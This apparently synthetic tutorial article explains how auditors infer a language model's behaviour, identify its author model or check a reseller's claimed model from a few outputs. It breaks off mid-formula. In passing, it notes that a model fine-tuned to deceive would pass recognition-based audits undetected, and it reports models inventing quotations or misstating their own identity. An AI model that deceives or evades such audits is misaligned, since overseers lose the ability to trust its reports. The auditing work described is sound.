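# Inferring a language model's dispositions from a small sample of its outputs

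## What a few outputs can say about a model

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It answers questions, writes code and works through tasks by producing one fragment of text after another. Anyone who relies on such a model wants to know its dispositions, or how it tends to behave. These include how often its answers are right, whether it flatters its users, which way it leans on a political question, and whether it would help with a crime. Most people have only black-box access, meaning that they can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the weights (the learned numbers that determine the program's behaviour) or the activity inside. They have only a few outputs, often from unrelated prompts, whose subjects have no evident connection with the disposition in question.

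How much a small sample of outputs reveals about a model depends heavily on the question. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, using forty one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet". But forty answers are only enough to estimate the rate of a yes-or-no behaviour to within about 15 percentage points, and they would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand conversations. A few formulas from elementary probability explain the difference.

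### One reply is one draw

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A fixed prompt and fixed settings therefore define one probability distribution over all possible replies, and each reply is a single draw from it.

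When a model's replies are very short, an auditor can compute their full probability distribution. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for 18 lines of open-weight models (models whose weights are public), using a request for a random integer between 1 and some upper limit. In most models, "17" and "17" with a space in front are different tokens, so Ansari added the probabilities of both spellings. Ansari also multiplied each by the probability that the model then stops, because otherwise the probability of 1 would include cases where the model goes on to write 17. The result has no sampling error. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from one small model, and its most common number made up 58.7% of the valid ones, against a computed 57.9%. Some commercial services return log-probabilities (the logarithm of the probability of each token) along with the text. If a service does not,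 an auditor has to estimate the distribution by sampling replies.

Temperature, which the caller can usually set, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each token is drawn. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, at 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and above 1 unlikely tokens come up more often. The highest temperature a service allows can still be too low to produce the intended mix of answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and got A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the most likely answer was about a million times as probable as the runner-up. They calculate that a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17 in those cases, but the service allows at most 2.

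A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the user's message, often without showing it to the user. It can change a model's behaviour substantially. *EigenBench* (2025) compared the values that five models displayed under five persona instructions, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, and attributed 79% of the variance in the scores to the instruction and 21% to the model.

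Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is the kind of fine-tuning that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. In all 15 pairs of models that Ansari could compare, the instruction-tuned model chose numbers less evenly than the untuned one. Google's Gemma 3 4B is an extreme case. Before tuning, it spread its answers fairly evenly over 1 to 30. After tuning, it gave 17 with a probability that rounds to 1 when Ansari started its reply with "Answer: ".

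A disposition is the probability that a model produces a certain kind of output in a certain kind of situation. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They sample prompts from a chosen distribution, sample a reply to each, and compute a score from the resulting pairs. In their first experiment, the prompts were 100 yes-or-no questions about sexual minorities, and the score was the share of hostile answers. Over 100 runs of the experiment, the scores varied little for GPT-4 and more for GPT-3.

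The choice of prompts is part of the definition of a model's rate of some behavior, which people easily forget. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object to single summary scores for bias or flattery because such scores shift with the mixture of situations in the test. Suppose a model gives way to a mistaken user 10% of the time in arithmetic and 60% of the time in history (both figures are invented). The same model would give way 35% of the time on an even mixture of questions and 20% of the time on a test with four arithmetic questions for every history question.

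It is a mistake to judge a model by one reply, and experienced users know this. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with thirteen researchers who use language models for open-ended work. One of them had her husband and a graduate student help run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times, because she wanted to see rare behaviours. She also described asking for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots could differ widely, but the boy was always Joe and the dog always Fido, a pattern she could not have seen from one story. Another researcher complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". The interviewees often read five to ten replies to get a sense of how a model responds to a prompt, and some wanted hundreds.

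Reif and colleagues found their thirteen interviewees through personal contacts, so the interviews document the problem but don't measure how common it is. A small sample can easily miss a behaviour. A behaviour that appears in 30% of replies will be missing from a single reply 70% of the time, and from all ten replies in a sample of ten about 3% of the time. One that appears in 1% of replies will be missing from all ten 90% of the time.

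### Three routes from a sample to a disposition

An auditor's sample consists of the outputs collected so far and the prompts and settings that produced them. The auditor can infer a disposition from it in three ways.

The obvious method is direct measurement, which means putting the model in the situation of interest many times and counting how often it shows the behavior. This requires no knowledge of any other model, but it takes many draws. It also assumes that the test prompts resemble the situations the auditor cares about, that the replies are scored correctly, that the draws are independent, and that the model behaves the same way in the test as outside it.

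In recognition, the auditor uses the outputs to identify which model wrote them, then looks up what other people have already measured about that model. The prompts can be unrelated to those measurements, and a few answers can lead to a record built from tens of thousands. But the model has to be in the catalogue, because a procedure that always picks the nearest entry will pick one even when the true model is absent. The record also has to describe the same version under comparable settings, and this is the assumption most likely to fail unnoticed. Parikh asked 31 questions four times each and still identified the right model in 91% of trials when a system prompt gave it an invented persona. The *EigenBench* figures suggest that a persona can change a model's displayed values a great deal. An auditor may therefore identify the model correctly but rely on a record that no longer applies.

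The remaining route is correlation, where the auditor relies on a statistical link between the behaviour in the sample and the behaviour of interest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer a favourable case. They pushed models from six families towards or away from traits such as risk aversion, and wrote test questions on which both too much and too little of the trait lead to a wrong choice. For example, given a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, a reckless model picks the $500 gamble and a very timid one picks the $10. For each question another model estimated the range of risk aversion that would produce the right answer, and the researchers then fitted the level that best explained the pattern of right and wrong choices. Levels fitted on one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks outside it. That link is between risk aversion in one setting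 and risk aversion in another. A link between favourite numbers and honesty would be much less direct and would need its own evidence. In either case the auditor assumes that a relation found in some models or tasks also holds for the model under test, and a developer's next round of training can break that relation.

### How many answers a rate takes

If a model does something with probability p, and an auditor counts how often it does so in n independent answers, the observed rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical distance between the observed rate and p. About 95% of observed rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, so Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that every test score be printed with its standard error.

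If a model shows a behaviour in 10 of 20 replies, the standard error is 11 percentage points and the 95% margin is about 22 points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 28% and 72%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replies, so halving it takes four times as many. At the same observed rate, a margin of ten points takes about 96 replies, five points about 384, and one point about 9,600.

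The formula is least reliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, and auditors often have small samples and hope for a rate near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 answers, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. When every answer comes out the same way, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that a model with 20 right answers out of 20 never errs. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. Similarly, a behaviour that never appears in n answers may still have a true rate of up to about 3/n.

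### How many answers it takes to tell two models apart

Recognition needs much less precision, because the auditor only has to choose between explanations. If a reply x has probability P(x) under one model and Q(x) under another, its likelihood ratio is P(x)/Q(x). Each independent reply multiplies the odds of the first model against the second by that reply's ratio.

Take two imaginary models. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, model P always answers 42, and model Q does so 30% of the time (an assumed figure). The auditor starts with even odds. Each answer of 42 multiplies the odds in favour of P by 1/0.3, or about 3.3:

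| Answers of 42 in a row | Odds for P against Q | Probability of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 37 to 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 412 to 1 | 99.8% |

A single answer other than 42 would have settled the matter the other way, since P never gives one.

The starting odds matter too. If P were one candidate among 165, and the other 164 all behaved like Q, five answers of 42 would leave P with a probability of only about 72%. Real catalogues also contain models that behave more like P than Q does. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. Against a rival like that, five answers of 42 multiply the odds in favour of P by only 3.5. One of the five other model families in the experiment also favoured 42, and Ansari found that 42 was the most common favourite for the range 1 to 100.

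The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), is the general measure of how fast the odds move. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when P produces the replies. It is zero if the two models have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. After n draws the logarithm of the odds has risen by about n × KL(P‖Q), so an auditor who accepts an error probability of α needs roughly ln(1/α)/KL(P‖Q) draws. In the example, KL(P‖Q) is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2, so an error level of 1% takes 4.6/1.2 draws, which rounds up to four. The same error level takes 19 draws against the rival that gives 42 in 78% of calls.

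For an ordinary disposition, the same formula gives a much larger sample. If one model gives way to user pressure in 50% of cases and another in 55%, the divergence between them is about 0.005, and telling them apart at the 1% level takes around 900 draws. Models are easy to recognise because they differ greatly in some behaviours, and the auditor can look for those. An auditor studying one particular behaviour has to work with however much the models differ in it.

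The rule gives the average number of draws needed, and an unlucky run needs more. A sequential test therefore recalculates the odds after each observation and stops when they cross a preset threshold. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) applies such a test to text and finds that the expected number of tokens needed to separate two models is inversely proportional to the gap in how well they predict it. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Qin use the exponential form of the rule to estimate how many queries a full audit will need, extrapolating from how fast errors fall over the first four queries in a pilot. They also show that evidence accumulates across independent queries, not within one long reply, so an auditor does better to ask for many short random strings than for one very long one.

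One bit of information is enough to halve the number of candidate models. Picking one of 165 equally likely models takes log₂ 165, or about 7.4 bits. A question with 100 possible answers can supply at most 6.6 bits, so one answer is not enough. Real questions supply much less. The information an answer gives about which model produced it is the variety of answers across all models minus the variety within each model. Variety across models falls when they share the same common answers, and variety within a model rises when it gives different answers to the same question. In *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), a census of 165 models using one-word answers, the median variety within a model was 1 bit, and the most common answer typically made up 71% of the replies.

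None of this tells the auditor whether the model is honest. If honest and dishonest models are equally likely to answer 42, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither these five answers nor a hundred more would change the odds that the model is honest. The answers help only if the auditor has separate evidence about the honesty of P and Q. Suppose earlier tests found that P made false statements in 5% of cases and Q in 20% (again invented figures). The auditor's best estimate of the unknown model's rate was 12.5% before the five answers and is about 5% after them, because the answers indicate that the model is probably P. All the information about honesty still comes from the earlier tests. If someone has since fine-tuned P to deceive without changing how often it answers 42, the estimate is wrong and the five answers can't reveal the error.

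### Many draws from one prompt, or one draw from many

An auditor who calls a model forty times can repeat one question to learn how the model responds to it, or ask forty different questions of the same kind to learn how the model responds to that kind of question.

Miller splits the uncertainty accordingly. Some of it comes from the choice of questions, because a model may be nearly certain to comply with one request and nearly certain to refuse the next. The rest comes from the randomness of each reply. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. With n questions and K replies to each, the variance of the average is (V₁ + V₂/K)/n, where V₁ is the variance between questions and V₂ the average variance of replies to the same question. Raising K shrinks only V₂. In Miller's worked case, where the probabilities for individual questions lie evenly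 between 0 and 1, V₁ is 1/12 and V₂ is 1/6. Forty calls then buy the following:

| Use of 40 calls | Standard error for questions of this sort | Standard error for one question asked, at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 questions, once each | 8 points | 50 points |
| 10 questions, 4 times each | 11 points | 25 points |
| 1 question, 40 times | 30 points | 8 points |

To estimate a model's average behavior over a kind of situation, it is always better to spread the calls over different prompts than to repeat the same ones. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for comparisons between models. For a fixed number of replies, one per prompt gives the least variance, provided that adding independent prompts takes no extra resources. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice examination for models, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM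 Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. A plan that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that spread the calls over more questions and wordings.

The prompts have to be independent. Ten questions about one passage partly test the same thing, as do ten paraphrases of a moral dilemma. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

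Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is worthwhile when that particular prompt matters, as with a question about a drug dose that thousands of people will ask. It also helps when replies to some prompts vary much more than replies to others. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) directs further samples to the prompts where uncertainty remains. In one test, this method needed 81–88% fewer calls to match the accuracy of sampling every prompt equally.

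Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness, which can change the disposition being measured and make the estimate less precise. Suppose a model takes a true-or-false test, and its probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. Its average score at temperature 1 is 67%. At temperature 0, it always answers a question correctly if that probability is above one half and never does if it is below, so the average rises to 75%. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold.

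When an auditor is trying to recognise which candidate model gave a set of answers, it hardly matters whether they repeat questions or ask more different ones, because they already know how each candidate answers each question and don't need to generalise to other situations. Parikh's accuracy was 90.7% with twenty questions asked twice each and 92.5% with forty asked once.

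## Recognising a model and its style from one text

Sometimes an auditor, such as a magazine editor with a suspicious short story, has a finished text but cannot query the model that wrote it. Attribution means identifying the model, model family or developer behind such a text. The auditor did not choose the prompt and usually does not know it. But a thousand-word text contains more than a thousand tokens, and different models may favour different words at each one.

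### Training a classifier on known outputs

If the auditor has a short list of candidate models and can collect plenty of text from each, a trained classifier works very well. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to five assistants: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 responses from each to train an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflect its content and wording. The resulting classifier identified the right assistant for 97.1% of responses it had not seen, compared with 20% for random guessing.

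The classifier needs little text. It was right about half the time from only the first token of a response, and its accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens. That fits what Zhang and colleagues found with long random strings. The choice of prompts matters little. Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on four open-weight models' responses to one collection of prompts and tested them on responses to another, and accuracy never fell below 88%.

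Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. Sampling settings are even harder to identify. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five temperatures had produced a response from one model, and it was right 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

A classifier can identify the model that wrote a text only if it was trained on that model's outputs. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and then gave the classifier Grok's responses, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

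### Where the signal lies

To find out what makes the models so recognisable, Sun and colleagues stripped or rewrote the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy among five assistants |
|---|---|
| The full response | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
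| The formatting, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

A much simpler classifier that weighed only single words and pairs of words still reached 85.5% accuracy. ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on" and used "the", "and" and "of" less than the others did. Formatting also helps identify the model. ChatGPT tended to put the key points of a list in bold, while Claude wrote plain lists.

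But accuracy was still above 90% after translation into Chinese, which replaces every English word, so some of the signal must lie in the content, such as how much detail a text gives and which points it includes. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, found the same with descriptions of pictures. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe the same 10,000 images, and a classifier correctly identified which model wrote each description 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy stayed above 95% when another model had paraphrased the descriptions, and was still 92.9% when only keywords were left. Claude's descriptions often mentioned the lighting and Gemini's often mentioned the camera angle, and these differences came from the models because the images were the same.

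Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each kind of alteration. The table therefore shows that a paraphrase still contains enough information to identify the model, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary responses would recognise a paraphrased one. An auditor who suspects that someone has disguised a text should train on disguised texts as well.

### Naming the author without a list

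Most auditors have neither a short list nor 10,000 labelled responses. Since the autumn of 2026, they can get a good answer by asking a leading model who wrote the text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested five such models as detectors. Each detector read one text at a time, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. The researchers asked it to name the developer, model family and exact version, quote the features that pointed to them, and say which features were decisive.

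The texts came from 34 models that 11 developers released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model was given the same 75 assignments: 25 short stories, 25 news articles on topics from October 2026, and 25 op-eds. The models refused a few assignments, which left 2,542 texts. The stories were typically about 2,000 words long, and the articles and op-eds about half that.

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each detector was right. A family is a line such as Claude Opus, and a version is a single release such as Claude Opus 5.5.

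| Detector | Lab, for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Lab, for texts from the other eight | Lab, all texts | Version, all texts | Family, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 10.7 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 5.8 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 7.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

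Fable 5.2 made two mistakes on the 973 texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both were on texts by Claude, its own family, so its success does not come from recognising its own writing. Sol and DeepSeek answered OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text, which mostly explains their scores.

The 99.8% means that if a model from one of the three large labs wrote the text, Fable 5.2 will almost certainly name the right lab. This is easily confused with what an auditor needs to know, which is how often Fable 5.2 is right when it names a particular lab. In this experiment, it was right 51% of the time when it answered Anthropic and 39% when it answered OpenAI, because it also gave those two names to many texts from smaller labs. When it named one of the other eight labs, it was right 79% of the time.

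These figures depend on how many of the texts came from each lab, just as the odds for one model against another depend on the starting odds. The eight smaller labs supplied 62% of the texts here. If they had supplied 10%, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 30% each, an answer of "Anthropic" would be right about 94% of the time at the same error rates. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly which models people use for the kind of text being examined.

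### Why new versions pass for old ones

Even the three best detectors rarely named the exact version. They usually named an older model from the same lab. Fable 5.2 named the correct version for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Opus 5.5 named it for about half of the texts from the three older models and for none of those from the 2026 models.

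A detector can only recognise a model or style that appeared in its training data, and text that people have labelled with a particular version takes time to build up online. Fable 5.2's training data run to June 2026, when some of the 2026 models had been public for only a short time. A lab whose style changes slowly has years of recognisable text online.

Desai and colleagues found a similar dependence on exposure when they asked the same detectors to name human authors. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in a Reddit forum over the past year, and behind 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. It also named the reviewer in 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The figure was 76% for reviewers whose names it rated as very familiar and zero for those whose names it rated as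 unknown. The reviews had never been public and so could not have been in the training data, which means Fable 5.2 must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing.

### Borrowed styles

The detectors made a different kind of error with smaller labs, often attributing their models' texts to Claude or GPT. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to its maker, the Chinese lab Moonshot, and 77% of texts by the next release, Kimi K2.6, but none by the one after that, Kimi K3. The three best detectors each attributed at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude, and they did the same with GLM-5.3, from another Chinese lab, Zhipu. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

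Kimi K3's novelty cannot be the whole explanation. It came out in July 2026, after the end of Fable 5.2's training data, but Gemini 4 Argon is newer still, and Fable 5.2 named Google for every one of Argon's texts. The difference is probably that Argon still writes like earlier Gemini models, while Kimi K3 no longer writes like earlier Kimi models.

One likely cause of these errors is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Desai and colleagues note that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude. They also cite Elon Musk's testimony that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and a US government advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5. The errors match these reports fairly well.

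Sun and colleagues had already shown that style can transfer this way. They fine-tuned two untuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of dialogues written by ChatGPT. Before the training, a classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy was 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both cases, the style depended more on the training text than on the underlying model. A later section covers whether other traits transfer with the style.

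A detector might also answer "Claude" because it doesn't recognise the author and falls back on a famous name. Desai and colleagues tested this by reading the detectors' reasons as well as their answers. They first identified the features each detector mentioned significantly more often for Claude's texts than for any other lab's. Then they checked whether the detector mentioned those same features when it attributed another lab's text to Claude.

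For most open-weight models it did not, which suggests that the detector was guessing. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were the exceptions. All three detectors noticed Claude's dry wit in these two models' texts. Opus 5.5 also noticed Claude's habits of returning to the opening at the end and closing on a quotation, and Argon noticed Claude's spaced dashes and asides in brackets.

The comparison with the older Kimi K2 is the most convincing part of the check. Both detectors found far more of Claude's features in Kimi K3 than in Kimi K2, even though they attributed the two models' texts to Claude at similar rates. For Kimi K2, the rate was 88% with Opus 5.5 and 93% with Argon.

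A weakness of this method is that the same detector supplies both the answer and the reasons, so one that has identified a text as Claude's may be biased towards finding Claude's features in it. That bias would not explain why the detector found more of these features in Kimi K3 than in Kimi K2. Desai and colleagues also compared the texts statistically, without relying on the detectors, and found the same shifts in style. The resemblance therefore seems to be real, but it doesn't prove deliberate distillation, since a model can also pick up Claude's habits from the large amount of AI-written text on the web.

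### What a style profile contains

A style profile is a list of the features that set one lab's writing apart from the others'. Desai and colleagues built theirs by pooling the reasons that the detectors gave when they named the right lab. They listed a feature only if the detector mentioned it in at least a quarter of the lab's texts of one kind (stories, news or op-eds), and clearly more often than for any other lab. The three best detectors described the large labs in much the same way:

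| Lab | Content and tone | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | Hedges its claims; points out gaps in the evidence; likes aphorisms | Curly quotation marks; no comma before the last item in a list |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Treats opposing views charitably; dry wit; quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
| Google (Gemini) | Piles up adjectives and clichés; invents named sources and quotations in news articles | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

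Fable 5.2 used such features to correctly name Gemini 3 Flash as the author of one of the stories, with a stated confidence of 40%. It cited a series of short, dramatic closing lines, but noted that several models write that way. The deciding evidence was a mixture of curly and straight apostrophes with stray spaces after them. It called the exact version a best guess.

A profile includes only the ways a lab's texts differ from those of the other labs in the comparison. If every model hedged equally, no profile would include hedging. A profile also depends on the kind of text. The detectors found remarks about missing evidence in GPT's news articles and one-line paragraphs in its stories. A feature can qualify by appearing in a quarter of the texts, so any one text may well lack it.

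A detector's stated reasons are also not direct evidence of what drove its answer, because a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. Sun and colleagues got better evidence by removing a feature and measuring how much accuracy fell. Detectors' explanations are more useful for identifying features that an auditor can then count directly, such as spaced dashes or invented quotations.

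### What models write about when nobody gives them a topic

In the experiments so far, somebody chose the subject of the text. Kwon and Zou (2026) tried to avoid this in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They gave 16 open-weight models short openings such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and sometimes only punctuation, and let them write up to 4,096 tokens. They also left out the chat template, the standard markers for where the user's message begins and ends. Without it, the models wrote stories, proofs, sermons and exam papers, whereas with it they tended to ask what the user wanted.

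Kwon and Zou collected 16,000 outputs from each model and had one of the 16, GPT-OSS-120B, label the subject of every output. The families turned out to have distinct preferences:

- GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, wrote about programming in 27.1% of its outputs and mathematics in 24.6%.
- Meta's Llama wrote the least about those two subjects. Its outputs included 9.1% literature, 7.6% psychology and 6.7% philosophy.
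- DeepSeek spent 19.9% of its outputs on programming and mathematics together, and 4.6% on religion. The share for religion was 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and below 0.05% for GPT-OSS.
- Qwen spent 22.7% on programming and mathematics, and often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

The models sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, and this too differed by family. It happened in 10.3% of Qwen's outputs and 1.9% of DeepSeek's. GPT-OSS mostly repeated formatting marks, while Qwen often repeated polite closing remarks, frequently with emojis.

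These shares depend on who does the labelling and on how the text begins. GPT-OSS-120B labelled some of its own writing, which could have biased the results, so Kwon and Zou also had two models from outside the experiment label a subset. All three labellers agreed on the subject 63% of the time, but the overall pattern for each family stayed the same. Even though the prompts didn't name a topic, article-style openings such as "This article presents," produced more medicine and biology than the others.

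A difference between 4.6% and 1.9% for religion is clear across thousands of outputs but hard to detect in one. Kwon and Zou therefore also trained a simple classifier on single outputs. It identified the right family 80.4% of the time, but the right model out of 16 only 49.6% of the time. It mostly confused models that differed mainly in size. Sun and colleagues, working with Qwen2.5, and Desai and colleagues, working with exact versions, also found that the family is easier to identify from one text than the individual model.

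The topics a model tends to choose for itself are a poor guide to what it can do when asked. In the experiment, GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its outputs, but Kwon and Zou found that it did not necessarily do worse on legal tests than the other families.

### From a name to a prediction

An auditor with a single text should first check whether a model wrote it. Leading models are now good at this. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 texts written by people. If the auditor knows the possible authors and can collect texts of the same kind from them, the next step is to train a classifier on those texts. Otherwise, the auditor can ask two or three leading models to name the author and quote their evidence.

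When a detector's answer is Anthropic or OpenAI, the auditor should check whether the quoted features belong to that lab's profile and whether a smaller lab's model with a borrowed style could have produced the text. If the features are generic, the name is probably a guess. Agreement between detectors helps less than one might expect, because the three best ones made the same mistake about Kimi K3.

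If a text is correctly attributed to a Google model, the auditor can expect more clichés and piled-up adjectives in that model's other writing than a GPT or Claude model would produce. The auditor also has good reason to check any quotations in its news articles, since they may be invented. Invented quotations are a matter of honesty as well as style, but this prediction comes from a task in which the models had to write news articles from little more than a topic and a length. Results from that task don't show how often the same model invents facts when someone asks it a question.

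Knowing which lab made a model does not identify the version, and published error and refusal rates are for particular versions. The detectors usually name an older release, so an auditor who trusts them will often look up measurements of a model that has since been replaced. Narrowing down the version requires either labelled samples from each version or a chance to question the model.

We can infer even less about the system prompt from a correct attribution. Sun and colleagues told four open-weight models to answer in a single short paragraph or to avoid all formatting. A classifier still recognised the models 93.0% of the time with the first instruction and 91.4% with the second, compared with 96.3% with neither. If a model is recognisable whatever its instructions are, recognising it reveals nothing about those instructions. Desai and colleagues ran all their writing models at default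 settings, so their results don't show how well a detector works when a model is playing a character or has picked up a style from earlier turns of a conversation.

The same problem applies to values, which in *EigenBench* depended far more on the persona instruction than on the model. If a campaign group instructs Claude to write op-eds for one side of a dispute, a detector might well use the quiet endings and spaced dashes to trace them correctly to Anthropic, but the opinions would be the campaign group's.

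## Checking which model is answering with a few questions

Many people use language models through resellers, which forward their requests to a model and charge for the replies. A reseller that claims to offer GPT-5 could answer with a cheaper model, and its customers would have only the text to judge by. Verification means testing whether a service runs the model it claims to run. This is easier than working out which model wrote a short story of unknown origin, because the auditor has only one claim to test and can choose the questions and repeat them.

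Asking the model for its name doesn't work. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, questioned 42 models, and only one gave its exact version. Several claimed to come from OpenAI, usually because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models.

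### What resellers serve

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited what it calls shadow APIs. An API is the interface a program uses to send requests to a model, and a shadow API resells access to a commercial model without documenting where the replies come from. The researchers found 17 of these services by searching the code that accompanies research papers. Authors had used them in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

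Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that compares a model's replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. In another three, the replies matched the right model, but much less closely than those from the developer's own service did. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but the replies most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Two services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but seemed to serve its ordinary chat model.

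LLMmap can detect a real difference between an endpoint and the official model but still misidentify what the endpoint is running, because it picks the nearest entry in its catalogue. It matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model. That match is hard to believe, because the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a test of competition mathematics, while the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B scored 3%. They were probably running some other strong model, or GPT-5 itself under unusual settings.

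An earlier audit, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), found a similar rate of mismatches. It tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and according to Bruckner, the outputs of 11 did not fit the original weights. Some of those differences may come from quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. Neither audit sampled the market at random, so 11 in 24 and 11 in 31 are not estimates of how often resellers cheat, but they do show that the problem is common enough to be worth checking for.

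### Forty one-word questions

In Bruckner's procedure, the auditor asks the model for ten things, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour, a random animal or the result of a coin flip. The auditor makes each request in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which gives 40 distinct prompts. A system prompt tells the model to answer in one word, and the temperature is 1.

The auditor first sends each question about 15 times to a source that certainly runs the claimed model, usually the developer's own service. These answers are the reference sample. Then the auditor sends the same questions to the suspect endpoint. Each cell now has two distributions of answers, P from the reference and Q from the suspect, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between them:

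JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

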